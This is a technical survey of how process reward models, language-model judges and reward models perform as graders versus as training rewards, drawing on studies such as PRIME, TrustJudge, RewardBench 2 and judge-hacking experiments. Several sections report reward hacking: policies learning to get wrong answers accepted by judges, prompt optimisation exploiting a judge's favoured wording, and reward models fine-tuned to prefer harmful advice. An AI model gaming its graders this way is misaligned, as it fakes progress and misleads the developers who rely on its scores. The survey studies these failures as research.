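Cui and colleagues compared three versions of the critic. One started as a copy of the initial policy, with no training as a critic, and learned only from the policy's fresh answers. The other two started from a critic already trained on 500,000 answers from other models, and the team froze one and kept updating the other. The frozen critic was highly accurate at first at telling right answers from wrong ones, but its accuracy fell steadily as the policy changed, while the accuracy of both updated critics rose. Policies trained with the updated pre-trained critic did better than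 those trained with the frozen one, and policies trained with the critic that started from the initial policy did best. The team suggests that this last critic suffered least from distribution shift because it had seen only the policy's own answers.

This is good evidence for updating, but the accuracy figures are for whole answers and don't show that the token scores became correct. Another of the team's experiments strengthens that doubt. With a basic policy-gradient method, the average benchmark score was 36.0% using checked results alone. It rose to 36.6% when the team subtracted the prefix's total score from the checked result, as they would with a value function, and to 37.8% when they instead added the token scores from the current token to the end.

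That last sum telescopes to the whole answer's score minus the prefix's score. The two versions therefore differ only in the whole answer's score, since subtracting a prefix score reduces noise without changing the average update. Part of PRIME's benefit may come from a second judgement of the whole answer rather than from giving credit to the right tokens.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the idea to agents that take a series of actions. It trains the critic on pairs of action sequences with a DPO-style loss, so it doesn't need the right-or-wrong outcomes that PRIME relies on.

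### Training the score of every prefix

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that the training target is at fault, not the log-ratio itself. Their model, IPVRM, divides each prefix's log-ratio by the prefix's length and trains the result to predict whether the full solution was right. The older method, Implicit PRM in the table, trains only the total log-ratio. Both learned from the same kind of outcome labels.

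| Base model | Finding wrong steps (F1): Implicit PRM | Finding wrong steps (F1): IPVRM | Best-of-n accuracy: Implicit PRM | Best-of-n accuracy: IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 25.1% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 20.3% | 20.7% |

Training on prefixes helped most when the critic had to judge parts of a solution. For three of the four models, it made little difference to choosing among finished answers. With Qwen3-0.6B, giving more weight to late prefixes improved best-of-n, while giving more weight to early ones improved detection of wrong steps.

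IPVRM also improved reinforcement learning. With Qwen3-8B, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 33.5% with checked answers alone, 34.4% with PRIME and 36.3% with IPVRM's scores added to the checked answers. The IPVRM critic also learns from fresh answers during this training. Its loss adds the log-odds of success on each problem to the score, which supplies information about problem difficulty that a log-ratio can't represent.

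IPVRM does not fully remove the mismatch. Training fits the prefix score divided by length, but the policy's reward for a token is the change in the undivided score. If the divided score stays at 0.5 throughout a solution, the undivided score grows by 0.5 per token, so tokens that leave the predicted chance of success unchanged still earn credit. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the token signal is not a difference in probabilities. They standardise it and keep the checked answers in the reward, which should limit the incentive to pad solutions.

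## Language-model judges tested as graders and used as training rewards

Many developers prompt a general language model to grade answers instead of training a critic. They check how often its grades match people's on a fixed set of examples, and adjust the prompt until the agreement looks good enough. They then use the judge's verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning, or as the score that an automatic optimiser tries to raise by rewriting another model's prompt.

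Using a language-model judge as a training reward differs from testing it as a grader in two ways. In tests, the judge often picks the better of two answers, but training usually needs a score for each answer. The test answers are also ordinary ones, while training pushes the policy towards whatever answers the judge scores highly.

### Scores that contradict comparisons

Suppose a judge scores answers A, B and C at 4, 4 and 3 out of 5. When it compares them two at a time, it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, define two inconsistencies, and this judge has both:

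- Score-comparison inconsistency means that the scores for a pair disagree with the comparison. A outscores C but loses to it, and A and B have equal scores although A wins.
- Pairwise transitivity inconsistency means that no single ranking fits all the comparisons, as in the cycle above. It also covers ties that don't carry over, for example if A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C.

With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, its scores conflicted with its comparisons in 23.3% of pairs, and 15.2% of the small sets of answers contained a transitivity violation. A judge's record on comparisons is therefore only a rough guide to its scores. But some of the conflict comes from the coarse scale. If two answers deserve 3.6 and 4.4, both round to 4, and the measure counts the judge as inconsistent for preferring the better one.

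The remedy for scores is to use a finer scale, such as 100 points, and take a probability-weighted average of the ratings, as Lee and colleagues did. Averaging helps even on a five-point scale. A judge that assigns 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to 5 would give 4.4, and one that assigns 60% to 4 and 40% to 3 would give 3.6, whereas both would most likely give 4 without averaging.

To compare two answers, developers commonly ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and record a tie if the verdicts differ. TrustJudge instead adds each answer's probabilities from the two orders. Suppose the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, with the remaining probability going to B. A then wins by 1.3 to 0.7.

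These changes reduced score-comparison conflicts to 14.9% and transitivity violations to 4.4%. Most of the transitivity violations involved ties, so even a poor method of breaking ties would reduce them. But agreement with human-checked verdicts also rose, by 1.2% to 6.9% depending on model size, which suggests that the probabilities contain information about quality.

### Why near-equal pairs may not matter

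Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that such inconsistencies mostly occur on pairs of nearly equal quality and do little harm when the goal is to rank texts. In the Bradley-Terry model, a text that is 0.1 points stronger than another should win only 52% of their comparisons, so a reversed verdict is hardly an error. At a gap of 3 points, the stronger text should win 95% of the time, so a reversed verdict is strong evidence of a mistake, but the usual measures of consistency count both reversals equally.

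Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with human choices on exactly 60% of pairs. The judges whose errors fell mainly on pairs of widely separated items recovered the human ranking much less accurately.

They then tested six real judges on 200 school texts and 200 student essays. Each judge compared every pair in both orders. A judge's consistency on the most widely separated quarter of pairs correlated at 0.90 with the accuracy of its final ranking. The correlation was only 0.25 on the closest quarter and 0.56 over all pairs, and neither was statistically significant. The smallest Gemma judge gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of the school-text pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet their rankings matched the teachers' about equally well (0.68 and 0.69).

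The experiment has only 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and both datasets come from education. The theory is convincing for rankings but doesn't carry over to training rewards. When a policy writes eight answers to one prompt, many of them will be close in quality, so close pairs supply much of the training signal. Systematic errors on those pairs add up over many updates, while random ones partly cancel. Brocai and Becker point out that a judge that gets the easy pairs right and decides the close ones by length is much better than one with the opposite pattern. That is true for ranking, but a policy trained on the first judge's verdicts would learn to write longer answers.

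### Tied scores and less accurate judges

A judge that rarely contradicts itself can still be a poor source of rewards if it gives many answers the same score. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied judges that grade medical and scientific answers with weighted rubrics like those in *Chasing the Tail*. A judge that marks each of four equally weighted criteria true or false can give only five different scores, while one that rates each criterion from 0 to 10 can give 41.

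Suppose a judge scores eight answers to one prompt, giving six of them 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0. Then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. If all eight answers tie, every advantage in GRPO is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

Zhang and colleagues trained two small policies with each of two judges and evaluated them on four test sets. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the final answers. Ratings reduced the number of ties in every setting and led to a higher average test score in 10 of 16 comparisons. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings led to higher scores in seven of eight comparisons, but most of the gains were small. The largest of these gains was from 0.557 to 0.589.

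Yet GPT-OSS-20B's ratings matched the reference labels less often than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings tested. A developer who chose the format by accuracy would have picked the one that usually trained slightly worse policies. The reference labels were true or false, so some of the accuracy gap may come from converting the ratings to that format. Breaking ties can also do harm, because group normalisation turns even a meaningless difference into a full-sized advantage. But the ratings were more repeatable than the true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight settings, so they were probably not just adding noise.

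The judge's accuracy and its usefulness as a training reward did change in the same direction when the team varied how many criteria it checked at once. Checking all criteria in one call lowered accuracy in 7 of 8 settings, usually produced more ties, and led to a better policy in only 6 of 16 comparisons.

The same judges were much better at choosing among finished answers than at guiding unfinished ones. Picking the best of 40 answers raised the average score by 17.2 points over a single answer. But when GPT-OSS-20B guided Llama-3.1-8B through scientific questions by choosing among four partial answers at each step, the score fell from 55.1 without search to 40.5. A wider search, with 20 continuations per step, reached only 51.0.

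### Agreement on a tuning set

Even when the type of verdict stays the same, a good test result may not hold on a larger set. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes a judge that rated the quality of code in software directories from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 directories, it exactly matched the human experts' scores on 80% of them. With the same prompt, it matched them on 51.9% of the full set of 54.

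Overfitting to the tuning set is a likely cause, but sampling error and a change in the labels could also have contributed. An observed rate of 12 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate from about 52% to 96%. The labels changed because human engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the rest.

In Wahi's study, four rounds of rewriting the judge's grading instructions did not improve results on the full set. Having the judge write its reasons before its score then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of five directories. Zhang and colleagues found that the opposite order worked better in training, where giving the verdict before the critique produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings. The advantage was clearest with a 3-billion-parameter judge, and they suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can lead it to the wrong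 verdict. Wahi used a frontier model, so the best order may depend on how well the judge reasons.

Wahi also used judges as targets for automatic prompt optimisation. In one case, the optimiser found wording that the judge favoured, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision in finding real defects did not change.

### Wrong answers that earn rewards

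Wang (2026, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*) measured this effect in reinforcement learning, using GRPO to train policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K problems. The judge read each solution without seeing the correct answer and was asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward was based on the probability the judge gave to "Yes".

Before training, Wang tested each judge on the policy's own solutions and calculated its AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. Wang also set each judge's acceptance threshold at the score that 80% of correct solutions reached. The table shows the results for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of new problems before training.

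| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong solutions accepted before training | Wrong solutions accepted in steps 101–150 | Problems solved at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 44.9% | 99% | 9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43.0% | 99% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45.0% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 26.8% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28.2% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 26.5% | 86% | 25% |
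| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16.1% | 47% | 33% |

The tests used the right policy and kind of problem, but training still made the best judge about three times as likely to accept a wrong solution. Most of the wrong solutions it accepted were fluent and confident, with ordinary mistakes in the setup or arithmetic.

Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy never rose more than 4 points above its starting value. To test whether the judges caused this, Wang repeated the training with rewards based on the correct answers. The larger policy then improved by 5.4 points, but the smaller one showed no clear gain, so the judges don't explain its failure to improve. They do seem to have caused its steep declines, since it still solved 32% of problems after training with rewards based on the correct answers.

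Part of the rise in accepted wrong solutions may also come from reinforcement learning itself, which makes sampled solutions more coherent under any reward. A coherent wrong solution is more convincing. Wang did not report how often the judges would have accepted solutions from the policies trained on correct answers, which would have measured this effect.

A higher AUC before training was associated with less exploitation later (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Two pairings that Wang chose in advance count against the rival theory that exploitation depends on how much more capable the judge is than the policy. The smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter judge had a wider capability gap than the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter judge, but the first pairing reached the same level of exploitation 3.5 times sooner. Still, 12 combinations are too few to separate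 the two explanations statistically. The experiments also used small models and no KL penalty, and the judges answered without reasoning first, so the speed and extent of exploitation may differ in larger systems.

### Accurate verifiers that ruin training

A judge that sees the correct answer has an easier task, because it only has to decide whether two answers are equivalent. But a good test result can be misleading for this kind of judge too. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) found this in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, when they trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on problems whose answers were equations, matrices and other complex expressions. They tested the verifiers on 168 difficult, human-labeled cases.

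| Verifier used in training | Agreement with human labels | Policy's average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 13.3 |
| math-verify, a rule-based program | 6.0% | 16.3 |
| general-verifier, a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model | 82.7% | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a general language model | 95.2% | 31.8 |

The rule-based program's 6.0% is artificially low because the test contains only cases where it disagreed with a strong model that was nearly always right. A verifier with 82.7% agreement nevertheless left the policy worse than before training. On another training set with mostly numerical answers, the same verifier raised the score to 29.9, almost as high as GPT-OSS-120B did (30.5). Its usefulness therefore depended heavily on the kind of answers it checked.

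As with process reward models, an agreement rate combines false approvals and false rejections, but a policy can exploit only the false approvals. CompassVerifier, a 3-billion-parameter verifier, had about the same agreement, 81.6%, but only 9% of the answers it accepted were wrong, compared with 17% for general-verifier. It rejected about a third of the correct answers, whereas general-verifier rejected 7%. Aggarwal and colleagues did not train a policy with CompassVerifier, so it is unclear whether fewer false approvals would have prevented the decline.

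Wang says that Yuzhen Huang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a study of rule-based and model-based verifiers for mathematics. Policies still exploited the more accurate model-based verifiers during reinforcement learning, especially the fine-tuned ones.

### A judge that stayed calibrated

The best evidence that a fixed judge can remain reliable comes from Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. Their judge, built on a 27-billion-parameter language model, reads a solution and gives the probability that its final answer is correct, without seeing the answer key. They average the probability over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then adjust it with

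reward = σ(a × log-odds + b).

They fitted a and b once, on 1,024 labelled solutions from four other models. The adjustment turns a probability of 80% into about 71%.

They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps with several different rewards and tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
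| Ordinary judge built on the same language model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

On the 25,600 solutions the policy wrote during training, the judge's probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge. The judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, with no sign of the growing overestimate that exploitation would cause.

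Calibration may not be why training succeeded. The ordinary judge also improved the policy, and its 1.3-point deficit is within the margin of error. Like a prompt offset, an error that shifts every score in a group equally has no effect on GRPO. Ranking correct solutions above wrong ones matters more, and both judges did this very well, with AUCs of 0.956 and 0.943 on the policy's own solutions. These are higher than any AUC in Wang's experiments, which fits the finding that better judges are harder to exploit. Training also included a small KL penalty, which Wang's did not.

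The judge was less reliable on the 1,758 training problems that the policy usually failed. On average, it gave solutions a 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. A policy trained only on these problems reached 74.1% on MATH500 with the judge's rewards and 75.3% with the answer key, a difference that could be due to chance. There was still no sign that the policy increasingly exploited the judge, since the share of wrong solutions that the judge considered correct stayed at 9–10%.

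The experiment covers one small policy, one random seed and only mathematics, with a judge about 16 times the policy's size. Agnihotri and Kapoor's company, FuturixAI, built the judge. The results show that a frozen judge can stay accurate for 100 steps, but not how long it would stay accurate in a longer run or against a stronger policy.

### Training the judge for the job

Instead of hoping that a judge's accuracy will carry over, a developer can train it on the kind of answers it will have to score. Aggarwal and colleagues do this in four steps:

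1. Sample answers from the policy that they intend to train.
2. Have a stronger model score the answers, and balance the data so that each score is equally common.
3. Train the judge with GRPO to reason about an answer and then score it, with a reward of 1 if its score matches the stronger model's and 0 otherwise.
4. Train the policy on the judge's scores.

They report that policies trained this way did better than policies trained either with judges that had learned from other models' answers or with prompted judges, including the larger GPT-OSS-120B. The judge still needs to be considerably more capable than the policy.

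This addresses the difference between the test answers and the policy's answers at the start of training. Like any fixed reward model, the judge can still become less accurate as the policy changes, unless the developer repeats the first three steps. It also learns any mistakes the stronger model makes consistently.

Another option is to make the judge's scores and comparisons agree. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, trained a judge for English and Indian languages that takes two answers, gives each a helpfulness score, and picks the better one. If the scores favour one answer and the judge picks the other, the contradiction appears in a single output, so a developer can penalise it in training without extra labels. Such a penalty would link the scores that reinforcement learning needs to the comparisons that people can check most easily.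 It can't correct a bias that affects both, such as a preference for long answers, because the scores and comparisons would still agree.

The judge scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, ahead of a judge with 235 billion parameters (87.3). On JudgeBench, its score fell from 88.3 to 83.7 when Raj and colleagues limited its output to 4,096 tokens, because it sometimes reached the limit before giving a verdict. They therefore recommend testing a judge with the same output limit it will have in training.

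A policy trained against this judge gained 13.2 points on a programming benchmark and 8.8 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. But it lost 24 to 38 points on tasks that ask for a short answer copied from a passage, usually because it put the right words inside a conversational sentence. When translating into English, it used the requested script in 24.5% of answers, down from 98.6%, and often copied the Indian-language source text instead. Further training to imitate the earlier policy's word choices recovered 81% of the losses on the affected benchmarks and kept all of the gain on MMLU-Pro and about three quarters of the gain in programming.

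## Reward models chosen by pairwise accuracy and used for other work

Developers often choose a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher score. Public benchmarks make this easy, since anyone can download the top-ranked model and use it without further training. The test covers only pairs of finished answers, usually written by models other than the policy. But best-of-n sampling requires picking the best of many answers from one policy, reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores, and reward-guided decoding requires scoring unfinished text.

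### Early signs of trouble

Before benchmarks existed for language-model reward models, research in robot learning had shown that an accurate reward model does not guarantee a good policy. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons of simulated robot behaviour. A reward model could correctly predict over 99% of held-out preferences and still produce a policy that failed at the task.

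Suppose a robot has to feed someone, and in every recorded pair the better attempt also keeps the spoon more level. A reward model that measures only how level the spoon is will rank every pair correctly, but a robot can earn full reward by holding the spoon level and still without feeding the person. Testing the model on held-out pairs from the same recordings can't reveal this mistake.

RewardBench (2024) was the first widely used benchmark for language reward models. It has 2,985 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. RM-Bench later reused RewardBench's prompts but varied the style and length of the answers.

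Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, compared reward models' pairwise accuracy scores with the performance of language models trained using them. They trained a language model with each of several reward models and put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. Among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse performance after training.

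The Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) benchmark is closer to actual use. It has two parts, one with 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena and one with 2,555 prompts whose answers a program checks for correctness. Each of these prompts has 32 answers from the same language model, so a reward model can't do well by recognising which model wrote an answer. PPE also tracks the quality of the selected answer as the number of candidates grows from 1 to 32. With many reward models, quality on programming problems rose and then fell, a pattern typical of overoptimisation. Averages hid some weaknesses. For example, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a very large reward model, picked the correct answer in 61% of pairs overall but in only 49% of programming pairs, no better than guessing.

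*Elephant in the Room* (2024), however, compared a broad range of reward models on a cleaned version of HH-RLHF and found that better ones led to better-aligned policies. Both findings can be true if accuracy separates poor reward models from decent ones but not decent ones from the best.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version of RewardBench and measured what its scores predict. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model must score one right answer above three wrong ones. If a model had a 90% chance of scoring the right answer above each wrong one, and these chances were independent, it would succeed 73% of the time. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

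The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If "red" scores 5, "green" scores 3 and a wrong answer scores 2, ordinary pairwise accuracy is perfect because both right answers outscore the wrong one, but training would favour red over green more strongly than green over the wrong answer.

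Malik and colleagues tested best-of-n by having Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned on example answers, write 16 answers per prompt for seven evaluations. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the answers the reward models picked. The researchers deliberately chose a fairly weak policy because stronger ones got most answers right, which left the reward models less to choose between. The benchmark may therefore predict less about best-of-n with a strong policy.

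They then used 17 of the reward models to train the same policy with PPO. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Nine of the reward models had started from the same model as the policy, or a later version of that model, and had learned from similar prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score of the nine. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, which may hide differences in how soon the policies began to decline.

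The benchmark did identify very bad reward models. Three trained on deliberately flipped preferences scored 42 or less and produced policies scoring from 38.0 to 56.4. Calculated from the published scores, RewardBench 2's correlation with PPO results is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without those three. Its correlation with best-of-n results is still 0.66 across the remaining 14. The original RewardBench has a correlation of −0.81 with PPO results on the same 14, which agrees with what Frick and colleagues found.

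### Model lineage

The negative correlation comes mainly from five reward models that did not match the policy's lineage or training prompts. Every reward model in the table was trained with the same learning rate for one pass through its data. Where a setup was run twice, the table shows the run with the higher benchmark score.

| Reward model started from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
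|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

With the same preference data, reward models based on Llama 3.1 Instruct did better than those based on Tulu 3 on the benchmark and in best-of-n, but worse in PPO. The strongest Llama-based model barely improved the policy. The two starting models share a base model, so a difference in post-training alone was enough to reverse the ranking in PPO.

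Malik and colleagues do not establish why lineage matters. They found that reward models give slightly higher scores to answers from their own starting model and its relatives, which might push a policy from a different lineage towards those models' answers. PPO's value model could also be involved, because developers often initialise it from the reward model. The experiment used only one policy and one algorithm, so lineage may matter less with GRPO, which has no value model.

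They advise developers to use a top reward model's data and settings to train a new reward model from the policy's own lineage, instead of downloading the top model itself.

A reward model can also have a dangerous fault despite a good average score. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models that, after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, preferred harmful advice in 86–97% of held-out pairs. Their overall benchmark scores fell by less than 5.5 points and stayed above that of an unmodified reward model built on Qwen.

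### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the policy gradient also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a policy writes a good answer with probability p and otherwise writes a bad one. As training raises the log-odds of the good answer, the expected reward rises at the rate

p × (1 − p) × (score of good answer − score of bad answer).

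At p = 0.5, the gradient is 0.25 for a reward model whose scores differ by 1, but only 0.0025 for one whose scores differ by 0.01, even though both models are perfectly accurate. The variance of the reward over the policy's answers is p(1 − p) times the squared gap between the scores, so a small gap also makes the variance small.

Multiplying every score by 100 would remove the difference in this example, so variances are comparable only between reward models on the same scale. Even then, a reward model may have low variance for a particular policy if it mainly distinguishes between answers the policy never writes.

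Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The paper also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. Training with the inaccurate model can be fast if it scores one excellent answer much higher than all the others. This is an extreme case, and the proof assumes exact gradients and a separate adjustable parameter for each answer.

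To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, using an existing reward model as the gold reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and stored answers from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between gold rewards while keeping their ranking, which gave it perfect accuracy but low variance.

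| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on policy's answers | Accuracy on stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on stored answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed gold reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. Even the uncompressed gold reward was slower than one of the proxies for the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts). With longer training, policies trained on proxies levelled off sooner, and their gold reward could fall.

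After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on stored answers. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of them built to be accurate but slow, so they don't show how often accuracy misleads in practice. The result for stored answers is more relevant to developers, because one using a standard benchmark would have favoured the proxy trained only on stored answers. Razin and colleagues found that training with such reward models worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

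The best reward model for training can also differ between policies. Suppose a reward model distinguishes excellent proofs from good ones but gives every weak attempt the same low score. It could help a strong policy improve, but a weak policy would learn almost nothing from it. When Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama policies, the one that produced the highest gold reward varied with the policy. High reward variance alone did not produce the best gold reward. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it increased the reward it assigned the most, but it was too inaccurate.

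### What group normalisation changes

GRPO's advantages don't depend on the scale of the scores. So if the compressed gold reward above had shrunk all the gaps by the same factor, the problem described by the theorem, that a perfectly accurate reward model can still be slow, would largely disappear.

Normalisation cannot make up for a reward model that barely distinguishes the policy's answers. If a good answer should score 0.1 above a bad one, but each score has random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the good answer will score higher only 59% of the time. Normalisation doesn't change which answer scores higher. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that scaling up the rewards did not change the overall pattern. They also used GRPO to repeat the comparison across policies and concluded that the theory's practical implications apply to GRPO too.

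### Errors that do no harm

Pairwise accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that errors can affect policy-gradient training in different ways. In their simplest model, the speed at which training raises an answer's logit, the number that determines its probability, is

probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

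Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 19%, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.64. The mediocre answer's logit grows about 17 times as fast as the best answer's, because the policy writes the mediocre answer much more often. Once the policy writes it almost every time, training barely pushes the policy towards the best answer.

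If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1, the average reward falls to −0.98. Only the best answer is then above average, so training moves directly towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that such a mistake can shorten training by an arbitrarily large amount if the best answer starts out rare enough.

Other errors make little difference. If a bad answer should score −3 but gets −2, and the policy's average is 0, training will usually discourage it anyway. An error on an answer that the policy almost never writes also has little effect at first. But the proof covers a fixed training time, and the highest starting probability it allows for such an answer shrinks exponentially as that time grows. So it doesn't rule out rare habits becoming common exploits in long runs.

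Shang and colleagues use these results to define harm-aware accuracy, which counts a test example as correct if each rejected answer scores below either the preferred answer or the policy's average reward for that prompt. If the preferred answer scores 1, the rejected one scores 2 and the average is 3, the example counts as correct even though the reward model ranks the two answers wrongly. Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt shifts all three numbers equally, so it doesn't change the result.

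They tested the measure with four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and 13 reward models. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and picking the reward model that scored highest on it usually lost less of the possible gain. But the rank correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative. With only 13 reward models, correlations this small are hard to distinguish from zero. Results with GRPO were similar.

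Harm-aware accuracy can be misleadingly high when the policy is much better than the models that wrote the test answers. All the test answers may then score below the policy's average, so a reward model that ranked them at random would still get 100%. The measure is therefore more informative when the test answers are about as good as the policy's own.

### Personalised reward models

The gap between ranking and use also appears in personalised alignment, where a reward model learns an individual user's preferences. Training a separate policy for every user is too expensive, so some developers use the personal reward model to guide a shared policy during decoding.

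Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether more accurate reward models guide a policy better. They scored each stored answer by adding each token's log-probability under the policy to a weighted reward for the prefix, then summing over all tokens. "Policy accuracy" is how often the preferred answer gets the higher score. On Reddit summaries, its rank correlation (Kendall's τ) with pairwise accuracy was 0.31 for the smallest policy and 0.08 and 0.09 for two larger ones. On PRISM, a dataset of varied individual preferences, the correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.29.

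The LoRE method had an ordinary accuracy of 82.6% and a policy accuracy of about 81%. The MPU method had an ordinary accuracy of 76.8% but a policy accuracy between 50% and 55%, below the language model's accuracy without any reward model. We would expect this gap if training on finished answers leaves prefix scores unreliable.

But policy accuracy may exaggerate the problem. With a weight of 1, a prompt offset of 1 adds 20 points to a 20-token answer's total and 30 to a 30-token answer's, so it can reverse their order. During decoding, the candidates at each step have the same length, so the offset cancels. A reward model could therefore have low policy accuracy and still guide generation well.

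Rezk and colleagues also compared generated titles for research abstracts with the researchers' own titles. Reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 points led to titles of almost the same quality. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, putting examples of the user's preferences in the prompt beat the best reward model by about 3 points on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap. This test measures what the system writes, although word overlap can miss a good title that uses different words.

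Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about benchmark scores in *Personalized RewardBench*. Their benchmark has 2,830 pairs of answers, one that meets a user's criteria and one designed to avoid them. They used six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers and to train a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with PPO. A larger language model then graded the results against each user's criteria.

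| Benchmark | Rank correlation with best-of-16 | Rank correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Ma and colleagues describe the link as strong and also report values above 0.9 on NDCG, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking. But the rank correlations in the table are Spearman's ρ, and on the same measure Rezk and colleagues' PRISM results range from 0.25 to 0.43. The two teams' correlations therefore differ much less than their conclusions. Ma and colleagues defend their rankings by noting that each accuracy figure comes from roughly 1,000 pairs per domain. That sample size makes each reward model's score more precise but doesn't remove the uncertainty from having only six reward models.

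### Which test predicts which use

| Use | Most informative test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Picking the right answer from several, as in RewardBench 2 or PPE | The main evidence stops at 16 samples |
| Reinforcement learning | Accuracy and reward variance on the policy's own answers, then a trial run | No quick measure has proved reliable |
| Reward-guided decoding | Quality of the text it generates | Needs human judgements or reference texts |
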